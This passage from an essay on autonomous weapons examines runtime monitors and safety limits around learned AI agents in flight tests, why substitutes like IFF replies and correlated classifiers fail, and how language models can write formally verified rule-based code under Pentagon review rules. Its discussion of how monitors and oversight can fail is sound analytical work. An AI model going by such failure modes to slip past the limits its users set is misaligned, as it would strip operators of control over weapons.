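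Tests in 2026 moved closer to combat. In one programme, an AI agent practised evading missiles over more than 100 test points, with pilots aboard who could disengage it, according to The Aviationist (2026). In April, an agent using live infrared data intercepted a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). A parallel programme installed another company's agent and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. This is close to a full combination of a learned agent and fixed limits, but Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not include how often the agent pushed against the rules or whether it broke any.

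None of these flights tested identification, because everyone involved knew that the T-38 was American. The X-62A also had a person aboard to take over if it tripped a safety limit, whereas an uncrewed aircraft would need a backup that can fly it home.

### Friends and civilians are not measurements

A monitor enforces an altitude limit well because an instrument measures altitude and a programmer can write the limit as an inequality. No instrument measures whether a helicopter is friendly or a lorry belongs to a farmer, so the monitor has to use a substitute, such as an IFF reply, a label from a network or an entry in a database.

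Each substitute can fail even when the software obeys the written limit. The Tornado in 2003, for example, gave no IFF reply. A limit that forbade attacks within 200 metres of any listed school would not have protected the school in Minab if its list came from the military's outdated database.

Adding a second, independent classifier is the obvious improvement, but it is hard to make two classifiers independent. Suppose a network wrongly labels 200 of 10,000 civilian lorries as launchers, and a second network has the same error rate. If their errors are unrelated, both will mislabel the same lorry only about four times. But if half of each network's errors come from dirt on a camera lens they share, both will mislabel at least 100 of the same lorries. The Patriot batteries that confirmed each other's mistake in April 2003 also lacked independence.

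Limits on area and time can still greatly reduce the number of friendly forces and civilians the weapon could encounter. CAPTOR, the deep-water mine, was acceptable largely because no civilians travel where it searched. Restricting a learned weapon to an evacuated square kilometre for 20 minutes gives some of the same protection, even if the weapon's recognition is mediocre. But somebody must know that the square has been evacuated, and there may be no useful limit of this kind over a city, where the hardest judgement is still left to the network or to a person who has time to look.

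### When AI writes the rules

In the second combination, a language model writes rule-based code during development, and people and other software check the code before it goes into a weapon. The finished weapon contains no learned model. It always applies the same conditions, which engineers can read.

The strongest form of checking is formal verification. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. For the air-base monitor, it might include "never unlock the launcher if the target is more than 8 kilometres away". A proof then shows that the code meets this requirement for every possible input, whereas tests can cover only a sample. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

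Proving code correct used to take experts years, so few projects did it. Language models have changed this because they can write the proofs as well as the code. Their fabrications matter much less here because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 test programs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), an average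 of about 750,000 lines each. Nobody will read that much, so users have to trust the proof checker, but they need to read only the statement of what Claude proved.

That statement means only that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one kind of processor and operating system. This would be valuable in a weapon, since an enemy could exploit a memory error to take over its software. But a program that marked every track as hostile could also meet this requirement.

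### A proof of the wrong thing

To prove that targeting software is correct, people would first have to specify what correct targeting is, and Patriot's history suggests where they would go wrong. An engineer in 1990 might have specified that the radar's window must shift by less than half its width in eight hours of operation. Patriot met that requirement, so the proof would have succeeded, but the battery at Dhahran would still have failed because it had been running for much longer than eight hours.

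The launch that killed Lieutenant White is an even harder case for formal proof. The launch logic worked as intended, so a proof would have certified the behaviour that surprised the tactical director. Writing the specification might still have helped if someone had shown the director the sentence "a launcher brought to ready will fire at once" and asked whether he agreed.

Faults can also lie outside the code that the proof covers. A post on the blog kirancodes describes running a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on a large number of test inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. In a weapon, the radar and the IFF equipment also lie outside the proof.

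The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code rely on people more than on proofs. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages the use of AI in software development. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, and the code must pass the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. Developers remain accountable for it, and projects must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

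These are sensible rules, and the record of models would help an inquiry, but the human review may be the weak point. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one careful reviewer would need 500 hours to read 100,000 lines, and AI can produce them far faster. A reviewer under pressure may approve code with too little scrutiny, much as a tired analyst approves targets. Proofs could rule out whole classes of error, which would give the reviewer more time to check the specification.

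AI authorship also weakens traceability, because a person may no longer have written each rule for a reason. If a model wrote the 10-degree dive limit, an engineer can still find and judge it, but perhaps no one can explain why it is 10. A project can preserve the reason by requiring a person to state and sign each limit before the model writes any code.

This approach does little to help recognise half-hidden vehicles. A model could write 50,000 readable conditions for recognising a tank under a net, but no one could judge them as a whole, and the specification would have to define what a tank looks like. The approach suits short programs with measurable requirements, such as the monitor around a learned component. AI could write that monitor and prove that it never unlocks the launcher outside the permitted area and hours, though an officer would still have to choose both.
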